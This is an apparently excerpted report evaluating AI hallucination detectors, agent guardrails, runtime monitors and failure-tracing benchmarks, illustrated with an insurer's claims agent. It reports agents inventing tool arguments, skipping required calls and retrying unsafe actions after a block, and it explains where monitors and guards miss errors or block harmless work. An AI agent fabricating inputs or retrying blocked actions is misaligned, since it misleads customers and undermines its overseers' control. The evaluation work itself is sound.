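Both results are about an idealised game with no prompts, no mistakes in the data and no limit on time or computing power. The impossibility result does not rule out checking a message against a policy, because the insurer's software can look up the limit, while the detector in the proof can't look up which world is real. The result also doesn't hold for a finite list of worlds, because the detector can discard the ones that conflict with its examples and choose the smallest that remains. An insurer with a fixed set of products and limits is much closer to that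 case, but its software still has to extract the claim from the text correctly, and its records have to be right.

The positive result guarantees less than it seems to. It doesn't establish how many labelled errors a detector needs, a question Karbasi and colleagues leave open. It also doesn't show that a detector trained on some errors will recognise new ones. And it concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, but the insurer needs to know whether a particular message is wrong.

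The insurer also needs labelled errors to measure a detector's recall, because with sound answers alone it can measure only the false positive rate. If 2% of answers contain an error, reviewers have to read about 5,000 random answers to find 100 errors. If the detector catches 90 of those, the 95% confidence interval for its recall still runs from about 82% to 95%. Reviewing only flagged answers would find errors much faster, but only ones the detector had already caught.

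## Controlled tests of hallucination detectors

Researchers usually get their labelled errors from shared benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions, answers and labels. Three benchmarks come up repeatedly in the studies of 2026:

- RAGTruth contains close to 18,000 answers that six models from 2023 wrote using supplied documents. People marked the words that the documents didn't support.
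- HaluEval pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones that its makers had ChatGPT write.
- HaluBench contains questions from several fields. A model judge from the company Patronus AI labelled each answer "pass" or "fail".

Belikova and Rykov call HaluEval's errors synthetic and RAGTruth's natural, because models made the RAGTruth errors while doing an ordinary task. A detector can do well on synthetic errors by picking up traces of how they were made, so it may not do as well in a live system. RAGTruth is also the closest of the three to the work of an insurer's agent that answers from policies.

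### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

Published scores for different detectors usually come from different models, questions and labels. Li and colleagues removed those differences by running 16 detectors on the same 17 datasets. Four small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), wrote the answers. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, then compared each answer with reference answers and labelled it correct or hallucinated.

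The table shows AUROCs for eight detectors. The "All datasets" column gives the average across the four models, and the other columns give the lowest and highest scores among them.

| Detector | What it uses | All datasets | RAGTruth | Summaries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Trained probe | 0.75 | 0.70–0.78 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.86–0.93 |
| MIND | Trained probe | 0.75 | 0.63–0.84 | 0.59–0.67 | 0.88–0.92 |
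| PRISM | Trained probe | 0.72 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.62–0.68 | 0.77–0.87 |
| Self-evaluation | Model's verdict on its own answer | 0.70 | 0.54–0.73 | 0.59–0.64 | 0.60–0.79 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.68 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.66–0.83 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Repeated answers | 0.66 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.59–0.70 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Stated confidence | A number the model gives | 0.61 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.50–0.69 |
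| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | 0.60 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.58–0.63 |

Li and colleagues conclude that no family of detectors is best in every case. On the smallest model, for example, methods that use token probabilities, methods that use only text and methods that read the model's activations all averaged 0.66.

Trained probes were the best detectors overall on all four models, with SAPLMA best on two and MIND on the other two. The activation-reading family still has a low average because it also includes several weak methods. But unlike perplexity, the probes were trained on 60% of the labelled answers in each dataset, then tested on more answers of the same kind. An insurer without labelled answers of its own can't expect the scores in the top three rows.

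Nearly all the detectors did poorly on summaries. The family averages ranged from 0.54 to 0.61, and the best single score was 0.70. Even these numbers overstate how well the detectors work, because Li and colleagues used the test answers to choose the direction of each score. They flipped any detector that ranked answers worse than chance, so no score could fall below 0.5. Under this rule, a detector that guessed at random would average about 0.53 on a test of 200 summaries and nearly 0.6 on one coding test with only 33 answers.

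The labels may also partly explain the poor results on summaries. Two faithful summaries of an article can cover different facts, so a judge that compares a summary with a reference summary may wrongly mark it as hallucinated. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on how complete the reference answers are.

The low score for semantic entropy applies only to the version tested, which used five new answers per question and, for technical reasons, a different entailment classifier.

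### When the prompt contains the answer

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue in *PARALLAX* that many of the high scores in this field come from badly built tests. They ran 22 methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, and repeated a few comparisons on 11 other models. In four of the datasets, including HaluEval, the prompt contained both the correct answer and the hallucinated one. A detector could therefore score well by picking up differences in wording, without detecting whether the model itself was likely to make the mistake.

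A baseline that compares only the words in the answers was built to show how much wording alone could reveal about which answers are hallucinated. It scored 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on a medical set and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

This baseline is weaker evidence than it looks, because its published formula measures how similar the hallucinated answer is to the correct one, and no detector has the correct answer in normal use. A high score shows that right and wrong answers differ in wording, but not that a particular detector relied on the difference. Some clearly didn't; SAPLMA, for example, scored only 0.54 on HaluEval.

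DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, scored 0.96 on HaluEval's original format but 0.62 in a rerun where the model wrote its own answers to the questions. A HaluEval score above 0.9 is therefore uninformative to a buyer until the seller explains what was in the prompt.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu consider the other two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, free of this problem. On HaluBench, DRIFT and SAPLMA both scored 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across all 12 models. SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56. But the word-comparison baseline scored 0.77 on HaluBench, higher than on two of the four datasets that they reject. (One of their diagrams shows the baseline's score as about 0.50, but their results table contradicts this.) The probes beat the baseline, so they probably detected something besides wording, but less than a score of 0.91 suggests.

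Training on one benchmark also did little to improve performance on another. In a separate test, DRIFT trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 on that benchmark but only 0.52 on RAGTruth. When trained on RAGTruth, it scored 0.31 on HaluBench, meaning it usually ranked sound answers as more suspicious than faulty ones. The insurer can't assume that a probe the vendor trained on public data will work on claims.

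### Three different results on RAGTruth

The studies disagree most sharply about RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, and call it an unsolved benchmark for detectors that read activations. But their results table contains two exceptions. A method that compares activations across ten answers scored 0.78, and PRISM scored 0.39. The other 19 scores range from 0.46 to 0.57.

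Li and colleagues scored as high as 0.84 on the same benchmark. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) probed a second model, the "observer", as it read the documents, the question and the finished answer. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 with four different observers. Averaging its score with that of LettuceDetect, a small text classifier that marks unsupported words, raised the AUROC to 0.92.

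| Study | Who wrote the answers | Who labelled them | Training answers | Test answers | AUROC on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The models under test | GPT-4o-mini | 60% of the set | 20% of the set | 0.51–0.84 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Unclear | Human experts | About 400 | About 100 | Mostly 0.46–0.57 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | Six models from 2023 | People | 15,090 | 2,700 | 0.88–0.92 |

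The small number of training answers is a plausible cause. DRIFT had 49,164 input numbers for each answer and only about 400 answers to learn from, so it could easily memorise them. Rathmayr and colleagues had this problem even with 15,090 answers. When they constrained the probe too little, one version reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training answers but only 0.80 on new ones. Restricting the probe to 512 combinations of the activations raised the AUROC on new answers to 0.89.

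But a lack of training data can't explain all of the gap, because some methods, such as token probability, don't need training. Token probability scored 0.52 on RAGTruth in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's test, while perplexity, which is calculated from the same probabilities, scored 0.62 to 0.74 in Li and colleagues' test.

Detectors with the same name can also differ between studies, so their scores may not be directly comparable. MIND was designed to work without human labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu kept to that idea and trained it on rough labels derived from the model's uncertainty, whereas Li and colleagues trained it on answers labelled correct or hallucinated. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.3-70B, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's version scored 0.53 and Li and colleagues' version scored 0.83.

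The labels may be the biggest problem. RAGTruth's human labels describe answers that six older models wrote. Hussain and Kantarcioglu use expert labels but also describe the model as responding freely. If Llama-3.3-70B wrote new answers, the old labels wouldn't apply to them, and almost any detector would score close to 0.5. If it read the old answers instead, its token probabilities would be a poor measure of another model's uncertainty, but a probe could still have worked, as the observer design shows.

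Li and colleagues avoided a mismatch by having GPT-4o-mini label the new answers. But a probe trained on a judge model's labels can learn to predict the judge's mistakes as well as real faults, and both would raise its test score.

The small size of the test doesn't explain the difference either, because a detector with a true score of 0.88 would almost never score 0.57 on about 100 answers. The test is too small, though, to distinguish most of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's scores from one another or from guessing, which would usually score between 0.38 and 0.62.

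Rathmayr and colleagues have the strongest evidence of the three, because people labelled their answers and they tested the probe on 2,700 answers it had not seen. They also cite earlier papers in which four other activation-based methods scored 0.80 to 0.86 on parts of RAGTruth. The errors in RAGTruth are therefore detectable, and the near-total failure in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's test probably reflects how they set it up. Finding the exact cause would require running Hussain and Kantarcioglu's 22 methods on the answers, labels and split that Rathmayr and colleagues used.

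That good result depended on the right training data. Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on up to 428,619 answers to general questions, which software had labelled by comparing them with reference answers. Those probes scored only 0.64 to 0.72 on RAGTruth. Other settings also differed, but much of the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the biggest of these differences. A few thousand labelled messages about claims could be more useful to the insurer than a much larger public dataset.

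### When errors are rare

The headline score of 0.92 comes from a test in which 35% of the answers were hallucinated. It also mixed answers from six models whose error rates ranged from 9% to 56%. In a mixed test, a detector can gain by recognising which answers came from a weak model. A deployer that runs a single model gets no such benefit, so the scores for each model are more relevant:

| Model that wrote the answers | Answers hallucinated | LettuceDetect | Probe | Both |
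|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The fall is much larger once the detector has to decide which answers to flag. Rathmayr and colleagues measure this with F1, a single score that combines precision $p$ and recall $r$:

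$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

At the default threshold, the best probe had an F1 of 0.76 on the mixed test and about 0.40 on the two GPT models. A detector would get an F1 of 0.40 if, for example, it caught 60% of the faulty answers and 30% of its flags were correct. Adding LettuceDetect raised the F1 to 0.82 on the mixed test and to between 0.56 and 0.58 on the GPT models.

Much of this drop comes from the base-rate effect. If the probe's precision and recall were both 76% on the mixed test, a base rate of 9% would by itself lower its F1 to about 0.5. The rest could come from a threshold that doesn't suit these models, or from errors that are harder to detect.

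There is some evidence that a better model's remaining mistakes are harder to detect as well as rarer. Both detectors had their lowest AUROCs on the two GPT models, and AUROC doesn't depend on how often a model hallucinates. The evidence is thin, however, because only 42 of the 450 GPT-4 answers in the test were hallucinated. The 95% confidence interval for the combined detector's AUROC on GPT-4 runs from 0.81 to 0.93.

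Combining LettuceDetect with the probe worked better than using either alone on all six models, apparently because they missed different answers. On summaries, for instance, the probe scored 0.84 and LettuceDetect 0.75, but LettuceDetect was slightly better on text written from structured data. Combining detectors doesn't always help. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu combined four of their methods, the combination did worse on TruthfulQA and RAGTruth than the best of the four alone.

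### Large models as judges

A deployer that uses a closed model can also prompt a large model to act as a judge. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges on HALUCHECK, a new benchmark in English and Chinese.

The main text test used passages from Wikipedia and answers from existing question sets. Language models inserted errors into them, such as a wrong name, a changed number or an invented detail. The judge had to decide whether each text contained a hallucination, or reply "uncertain" for half a mark. If it found an error, it had to quote the faulty words and correct them. It had no source document, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training.

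A second test used records of agents at work. Some contained an inserted error in the agent's plan, in a tool call or in its reading of a tool's result. The judge had to detect the error and name the step where it first appeared. These are the English results for five of the models, in per cent:

| Judge | Detecting errors in text | Locating them (F1) | Correcting those it located | Detecting errors in agent records | Naming the first faulty step |
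|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85 | 73 | 86 | 72 | 76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82 | 60 | 73 | 72 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72 | 47 | 65 | 66 | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71 | 43 | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55 | 24 | 21 | 53 | 54 |

Half of the texts and records were sound, so a judge could score 50% in either detection column by always giving the same verdict. GPT-5.4 scored clearly above 50% on text, but it was much worse at finding the faulty words. If it flagged a message, the insurer's clerk might still have to search the whole text for the mistake.

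The agent results matter more to the insurer. An agent that reads a $5,000 limit and reports $50,000 has misread a tool's result, which is one of the errors that Qiu and colleagues inserted. The evidence is in the record, so the judge doesn't need outside facts. Even so, no judge scored above 72% in English. In Chinese, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65% and most of the others scored close to 50%.

Qiu and colleagues also gave the judges descriptions of people and things that don't exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored only 53% and 54% for recall on the English ones. These scores make the judges look worse than they were, because an "uncertain" reply again earned half a mark and both judges gave that reply more than 90% of the time. The published figures imply that they flagged all the rest, so they never accepted a made-up description as true. A guardrail that held "uncertain" messages as well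 as flagged ones would have stopped every made-up description, although it would also hold some sound messages.

Five of the open models did better on altered text when allowed to reason before answering. Web search usually helped more, and the weaker models gained most from it. Extra training was less dependable. Qiu and colleagues trained two open models on 5,000 pairs of sound and altered samples, and both improved on HALUCHECK. On outside benchmarks, they got better at Chinese text but worse at English text and agent records.

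All the errors in HALUCHECK are synthetic. Qiu and colleagues report that models that do well on it also tend to be good at finding natural errors. This is a reason to trust the ranking of the judges, but the percentages could be quite different on real mistakes.

### Invented arguments in tool calls

An agent can also make up a value that a tool requires. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks to fly to Sydney without giving a date, which the booking tool needs. The agent should ask for the date. If it makes up a plausible one instead, the call has the right format and passes a schema check. An AI agent that handles insurance claims could make up the date of a burst pipe in the same way.

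Vijayvargiya and Lokesh of Samsung had a large model play customers who revealed their requests bit by bit. They counted an argument as invented if the customer had not yet stated or implied it, even if it happened to be right. They trained the detectors on 5,000 scenarios, and a person checked the test labels.

Their own detector is an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the agent's model. It processes the tool call as the agent writes it and then names any unsupported argument. They compared it with a separate model that they had trained as a judge on the same data, and with older methods:

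| Detector | Qwen3-4B, similar tasks | Qwen3-4B, new kinds of task | Llama-xLAM-2-8B, similar tasks | Llama-xLAM-2-8B, new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 0.966 | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.649 |
| Separate judge | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.903 | 0.630 |
| Linear probe | 0.782 | 0.616 | 0.833 | 0.514 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.639 | 0.460 | – | – |

(The comparison is slightly uneven. The adapter and the judge also had to deal with calls to the wrong tool, which the researchers left out of the test for the other two methods.)

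Semantic entropy did badly because the agent tended to repeat its fabrications. Comparing repeated answers also gave weak results on tool calls in Li and colleagues' test.

The high score of 0.966 does not guarantee similar results elsewhere. With a different agent model and unfamiliar tasks, the same method scored only 0.649 (last column). The adapter also requires access to the model's weights, so a deployer with a closed model could use only the separate judge.

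AUROC also doesn't show how many errors a detector catches when false alarms must be rare. At a false positive rate of 1%, the adapter caught only 39% of the invented arguments in its best setting, the judge caught 28% and the linear probe 4%. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate would still interrupt about a quarter of tasks with 30 tool calls and no invented arguments. The adapter also missed some partly invented values. For example, if a user said "2 PM" and the tool needed a full date and time, the agent might make up the date without the adapter flagging it.

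### What buyers can learn about products on sale

Most of these results are for research methods. Rathmayr and colleagues came closest to testing ready-made products when they compared two detectors that anyone can download. On the mixed RAGTruth test, LettuceDetect had an AUROC of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.79, while MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents, had 0.66 and 0.58. Ranking the answers by length alone also gave an AUROC of 0.66, and flagging every answer would have given an F1 of 0.52.

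LettuceDetect might not be that much better on insurance policies, because its makers trained it on RAGTruth's training answers, which are the same kind of material as the test. Two of the three researchers who ran the comparison also built LettuceDetect.

Li and colleagues cite one earlier benchmark, HalluMix, that compares the kinds of detectors companies deploy, including closed-source ones. Their own study covers only research methods. None of the studies described here runs commercial detectors and research probes on the same answers, so the insurer can't learn from them whether a paid product beats a probe its own engineers could train.

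The remaining evidence is what vendors publish about their own products, such as the papers from Deepchecks and FlowX.AI. A vendor that tests its own product can choose the questions, the definition of a fault and the threshold. AWS, for example, left ambiguous translations out of its 99% figure.

Belikova and Rykov show how much the scoring method alone can change a result. They scored one detector's output against four versions of the correct labels, which marked the same error by character, word, entity or sentence. The score ranged from 0.27 to 1.00. They also proposed a measure that gives credit for marking any part of a faulty passage, but showed that a detector could get a perfect score by marking a single character in each passage, which covered about 3% of the faulty text.

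Human labels don't completely solve this, because people disagree about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov looked at 6,280 pairs of differing annotations from a benchmark in which several people marked the same answers. In 22% of the pairs, both people marked the same places, but one drew the boundaries more tightly. Vendors with equally good products could therefore report very different scores for locating errors.

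A fair comparison would run every product on the same answers and score it with the same labels and metric. The insurer could do this with the messages it labels to find its base rate. It would have to set each threshold on one part of the sample and measure performance on the rest, because a threshold chosen on the test answers makes a detector look better than it is.

Published tests are also a poor substitute because they use older models. The answers in RAGTruth come from 2023. Li and colleagues, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu, used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the newest judges in HALUCHECK are from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of these studies tests a detector on answers from GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. If the pattern in the GPT-4 answers holds, these newer models' mistakes will be harder to detect than the ones the detectors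 were trained on.

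## Controlled tests of guardrails and failure tracing in agents

Researchers can test a detector just by comparing its scores with labels. A guardrail also changes what an agent does next, so to test it they have to run whole tasks with and without it and compare the results.

### Three guardrails against ordinary mistakes

In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 580 scenarios for agents that handle customer service, email, calendars, finance, business data and company documents. The tools gave scripted replies, and in 182 scenarios those replies added difficulties such as errors or missing data. A run passed only if the agent's answer was right and it had made the expected tool calls in the expected order.

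The best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 on Vectara's platform, passed 74.8% of scenarios. Each model's scores varied by no more than four points across LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara, the frameworks (software packages) that ran the agents. Longer tasks were much harder, with Opus 4.5 passing 82.3% of scenarios that needed one round of tool calls and 51.2% of those that needed seven. These models are about a year old, so newer ones may well fail less often.

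The table below shows the results for LlamaIndex. The middle three columns show the most common types of error in each model's tool use, in per cent, and the last column shows the gain from the guardrails, in points.

| Model | Passed (%) | Skipped a required call | Repeated a call | Chose the wrong tool | Gain from guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 46 | 22 | 15 | 5.7 |
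| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3 | 52 | 21 | 14 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 70.8 | 57 | 21 | 13 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.8 | 40 | 29 | 15 | 2.8–7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.1 | 55 | 22 | 13 | 2.8–7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2 | 39 | 30 | 24 | 7.7 |

Naik and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to skip calls, while weaker models choose or repeat the wrong ones. But GPT-OSS-120B, one of the weakest models, mostly skipped calls.

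The three guardrails ran on LlamaIndex before each round of tool calls. One checked the arguments, one checked whether the agent had skipped a required tool, and one checked for redundant or irrelevant calls. If any guardrail found a problem, the agent received an explanation and could try again. After two failed retries, the guardrail blocked the call and alerted a person.

With Opus 4.5, the guardrails turned 30 of 151 failures into passes and 2 of 429 passes into failures, which raised the pass rate from 74.0% to 78.8%. The table shows a larger gain, 5.7 points, probably because it gives the six domains equal weight. Models can give different results on a second run, but chance alone should cause about as many changes in each direction, so the gain is probably real.

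The paper calls the 2 in 429 a false positive rate of 0.5%, but this counts spoiled tasks, not mistaken objections to tool calls.

Four-fifths of the failures remained, probably for two reasons. First, in about 8% of Opus 4.5's runs, which made up nearly a third of its failures, the agent took the right actions but gave a wrong answer, so a check on tool calls had nothing to correct. Second, the guardrails run only when the agent proposes a tool call. If the insurer's agent approved a claim in writing without looking up the policy, nothing would trigger the check for skipped steps. Among the four models for which exact gains are available, those that skipped calls most often gained least, which fits the second explanation.

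Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios and the expected tool calls, judged the runs and powered all three guardrails, although the paper calls the guardrails "rule-based". Using the same model for all these roles could inflate the gain. For example, if Sonnet tends to look up a customer's profile first, the expected sequence will probably include that lookup, the guardrail will tell the agent to make it, and the judge will reward it, even if the task didn't need it.

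Naik and colleagues required two people to approve every scenario and removed scenarios that had several valid solutions. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 56 of 60 cases, but with a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 97%. The sample also doesn't show whether the judge was equally accurate on runs with and without guardrails. Powering the guardrails with a different company's model would be a better test. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the three frameworks, although they tested the guardrails only on LlamaIndex.

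### Rules that block harmless actions

A poorly chosen rule can block a lot of good work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when data changes after an agent reads it and before the agent acts. While the insurer's agent prepares a payment, a clerk might add a phone note to the claim, or the customer might cancel the policy. Only the cancellation should stop the payment.

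The researchers compared three checks on 16 kinds of database operation, such as restarting a job or granting someone access:

| Check | When it blocks an action | Harmless changes that triggered a block |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Anything the system tracks has changed | 100% |
| Version | The record itself has changed | 80% |
| Condition | A fact that the action depends on no longer holds | 0% |

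None of the three let through a harmful change of the kinds the researchers had written conditions for. Without any check, 45.5% of all actions in this test were unsafe.

The 80% figure comes from how the test cases were designed, so it isn't an estimate for live systems. The version check blocked every action whose record had changed and none where the change was elsewhere, and in 80% of the harmless cases the change was to the action's own record. In the busiest setting of a second experiment, where changes arrived at random times, the version check wrongly blocked between 5% and 46% of all attempts, depending on how many of the changes were harmless.

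The condition check has the opposite weakness, because it misses dangers that its conditions don't mention. The researchers tested it on five of these, such as an approval that expired after the agent read it, and it missed all five. The version check stopped three of them. An insurer that uses conditions therefore has to think of every fact that could make a payment wrong. If it uses versions instead, it has to accept that phone notes will cause some blocks.

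The version check also has to use a version number kept by the surrounding software, not one supplied by the agent. No actions were unsafe when the software kept the number, but 4.9% were when the agent supplied it, because some models wrote a different number from the one they had seen. The insurer's payment rule has the same weakness if the agent supplies the claim number.

The explanation an agent gets after a block can also affect whether it tries the same action again. Zheng, Long and colleagues gave four small open models different explanations for a correct block. When the notice mentioned only a version change and came with possibly outdated data, the models retried the unsafe action 48.2% of the time. When it named the failed condition and gave the current value, they retried 1.6% of the time. The guardrail would have stopped these retries as well, but each one takes time and a clerk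 may have to handle it.

The same paper cites a test from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, in which Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through five generic monitoring rules. The rules required approval before risky actions such as deleting data, sending files or moving money. They fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 38%) by GPT-4o in AgentDojo, a security benchmark.

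The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the rules fired whenever an agent took one of the listed actions. As Kekatos and colleagues point out, a list of keywords would have given the same results. The rules fired on 79.2% of harmless runs in the banking tasks, where payments are routine, and on 11.1% in the travel tasks. The overall figure therefore depends largely on the mix of tasks, and it doesn't show how the rules would perform at an insurer that records its approvals where the rules can access them. No agent was running during the replay, so the test also couldn't measure how many tasks blocking would have ruined. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rate too high for blocking and suggest using the rules to choose runs for people to review.

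### Slower guards and unfinished tasks

The version check took a median of 0.10 milliseconds and the condition check took 0.19. A guard that uses a language model takes far longer. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained a small model to examine each tool call before it runs. Each check took about 600 milliseconds, and the average task needed 4.2 checks, which added 2.5 seconds, or 7% of the total time. A customer in a chat might not notice the delay, but at the same speed, a task with 30 tool calls would take about 18 seconds longer.

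The paper reports that StepGuard lowered the completion of harmless tasks by 2.8 points on average, but that average covers only two of the three benchmarks in the test. These are the percentages of harmless tasks that the same agent completed:

| Guard | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7 | 73.3 | 70.9 |
| StepGuard | 90.7 | 66.7 | 52.8 |
| TS-Guard | 92.8 | 70.0 | 58.4 |
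| ShieldAgent | 85.3 | 70.0 | 18.7 |

On AgentHarm, which the average leaves out, StepGuard lowered the score by 18 points and ShieldAgent lowered it by 52. StepGuard also wrongly flagged 24% of the safe records in a separate set of 100 human-checked records. Half of the safe records contained an attack that had not led to an unsafe action, so they were probably harder to judge than ordinary traffic.

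Guards of this type exist mainly to stop deliberate attacks, and in laboratory tests the better ones prevent most but not all of them.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, compared the delay and false alarms of seven guards on four security benchmarks. A false alarm here means that the guard interrupted or flagged a harmless task at least once. Six of the seven are shown below, with false positive rates in per cent:

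| Guard | Seconds per check | SafetyDrift | AgentDojo | Agent Security Bench | ASSE-Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 0.02–0.03 | 3.7 | 29.4 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| TRACES | 0.07–0.11 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 21.8 | 36.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.13–0.45 | 77.8 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 0.8–1.2 | 59.3 | 19.6 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| GuardAgent | 5.3–7.0 | 66.7 | 30.6 | 3.5 | 22.2 |
| SafePred | 7.3–19.4 | 44.4 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 30.8 |

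None of these guards has a consistent false positive rate across different sets of tasks. Llama Guard 4 raised no false alarms on one benchmark but flagged more than three-quarters of the harmless tasks in another. The slowest guards weren't consistently more precise.

DreamGuard's best result comes from SafetyDrift, which its developers also used to train it and set its thresholds. With the same thresholds, it raised false alarms on 29.4% of harmless AgentDojo tasks. The 3.7% false-alarm rate on SafetyDrift is also uncertain. Every figure in the SafetyDrift column is a multiple of 1/27, so the test apparently had only 27 harmless tasks and DreamGuard raised one false alarm. The true rate could be as high as 18%.

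### A monitor that mostly withheld answers

A guardrail can reduce the number of wrong answers just by letting fewer answers through. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) examined a simple monitor that withheld an answer if the agent had made two tool errors or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. The monitor took about 7 microseconds per trace. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the agent model, it appeared to cut wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8%.

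The monitor had withheld 33.5% of the answers. If a share $w$ of answers is wrong and a guardrail withholds a random share $a$ of them, the share of tasks that still get a wrong answer is

$$w(1 - a) = 0.558 \times (1 - 0.335) = 0.371$$

Random withholding would thus have cut wrong answers to 37.1%. Only about 4 of the 23 points came from choosing which answers to withhold.

Even those 4 points depended on how Gurram measured correctness. The first scoring method checked for words from a stored reference answer, but those references only described the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so an answer that gave the wrong temperature for Mumbai could count as correct. Gurram then wrote a program that recomputed the right tool results and compared them with the agent's calls and answer. On the same 306 traces, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% by the first method and 5.6% by the second,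 largely because it often wrote an answer without running any tool.

The program could check 475 of the monitor's 600 tasks. The agent got 144 of these right without the monitor and 41 right with it. The monitor withheld answers on 186 of these tasks, and the unmonitored agent had answered 100 of those wrongly. Picking 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. Some of this difference is noise, since two identical runs of this model disagree on about 15% of labels, but the results clearly don't show that the monitor can pick out wrong answers. Gurram withdrew earlier claims that it helped.

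The rule about numbers did particularly badly, partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures. An insurer could make the same mistake with a rule meant to catch amounts such as "$50,000". The rule about tool errors did better under the first scoring method, but the test setup had caused many of those errors by not telling the models what arguments the tools needed. Once the models had that information, the rule fired on only 2.7% of traces.

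The monitor also missed a more worrying kind of error. Gurram replaced one argument in the agent's first tool call with a valid but wrong one, such as a different city or patient. The monitor's tool-error rule fired about as often as before because the altered calls ran normally. According to the program, the share of wrong final answers rose by 22 percentage points. A panel of three model judges, which compared the answers with the vague references, detected a rise of only 2.5 points. The neighbour's claim number in the insurer's case is the same kind of error.

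These tests used simulated tools, older models and an unusual setup, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products. Even so, an insurer that counts only the wrong answers that reach customers can improve its record by answering fewer questions. It should also count the correct answers that get through, and compare its guardrail with one that withholds the same number of answers at random.

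### Finding the step that went wrong

After an agent fails a task, someone has to find the step in the trace that caused the failure. Researchers call this failure attribution. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), doing this by hand is slow and inconsistent on traces with dozens or hundreds of steps, and language models can be unreliable on long traces.

The step that counts as the right answer can also depend on what a benchmark asks for. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) explains that some benchmarks mark the step that caused the failure, while others mark the earliest error from which the agent doesn't recover or the first visible sign of trouble. In the insurer's case, the cause is the model call that turned $5,000 into $50,000. If a reviewer overlooks the promise in the message, the first visible sign may be the payment. The payment mistake becomes hard to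 undo only when the money is sent.

Two benchmarks from 2025 started much of this work. Who&When has 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. *CatchBench* (2026) describes TRAIL as a set of 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors. Newer collections are bigger or have longer traces. One of them, TrajErrBench from *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), includes customer-service agents.

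| Benchmark | Traces | Steps per trace | How the errors arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | 22 on average | During normal runs |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | 7.5 on average | Researchers inserted them |
| TrajErrBench | 486 | Up to about 120 | During normal runs |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 156 on average | During normal runs |

Scores have improved since the first tests but are still low. In June, *FALAT* (2026) reported results on the algorithm-generated and hand-crafted traces in Who&When. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model working alone, named the exact step at fault in 38.8% of the algorithm-generated traces and 18.9% of the hand-crafted ones. FALAT, which has a model search back through the steps that depend on each other, reached 46.0% and 29.1%. It was much better at naming the responsible agent, scoring 68% and 73%.

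A reviewer who starts at the step FALAT names would therefore find the cause there in fewer than half of the cases. Picking one of 22 steps at random would be right far less often, about 5% of the time.

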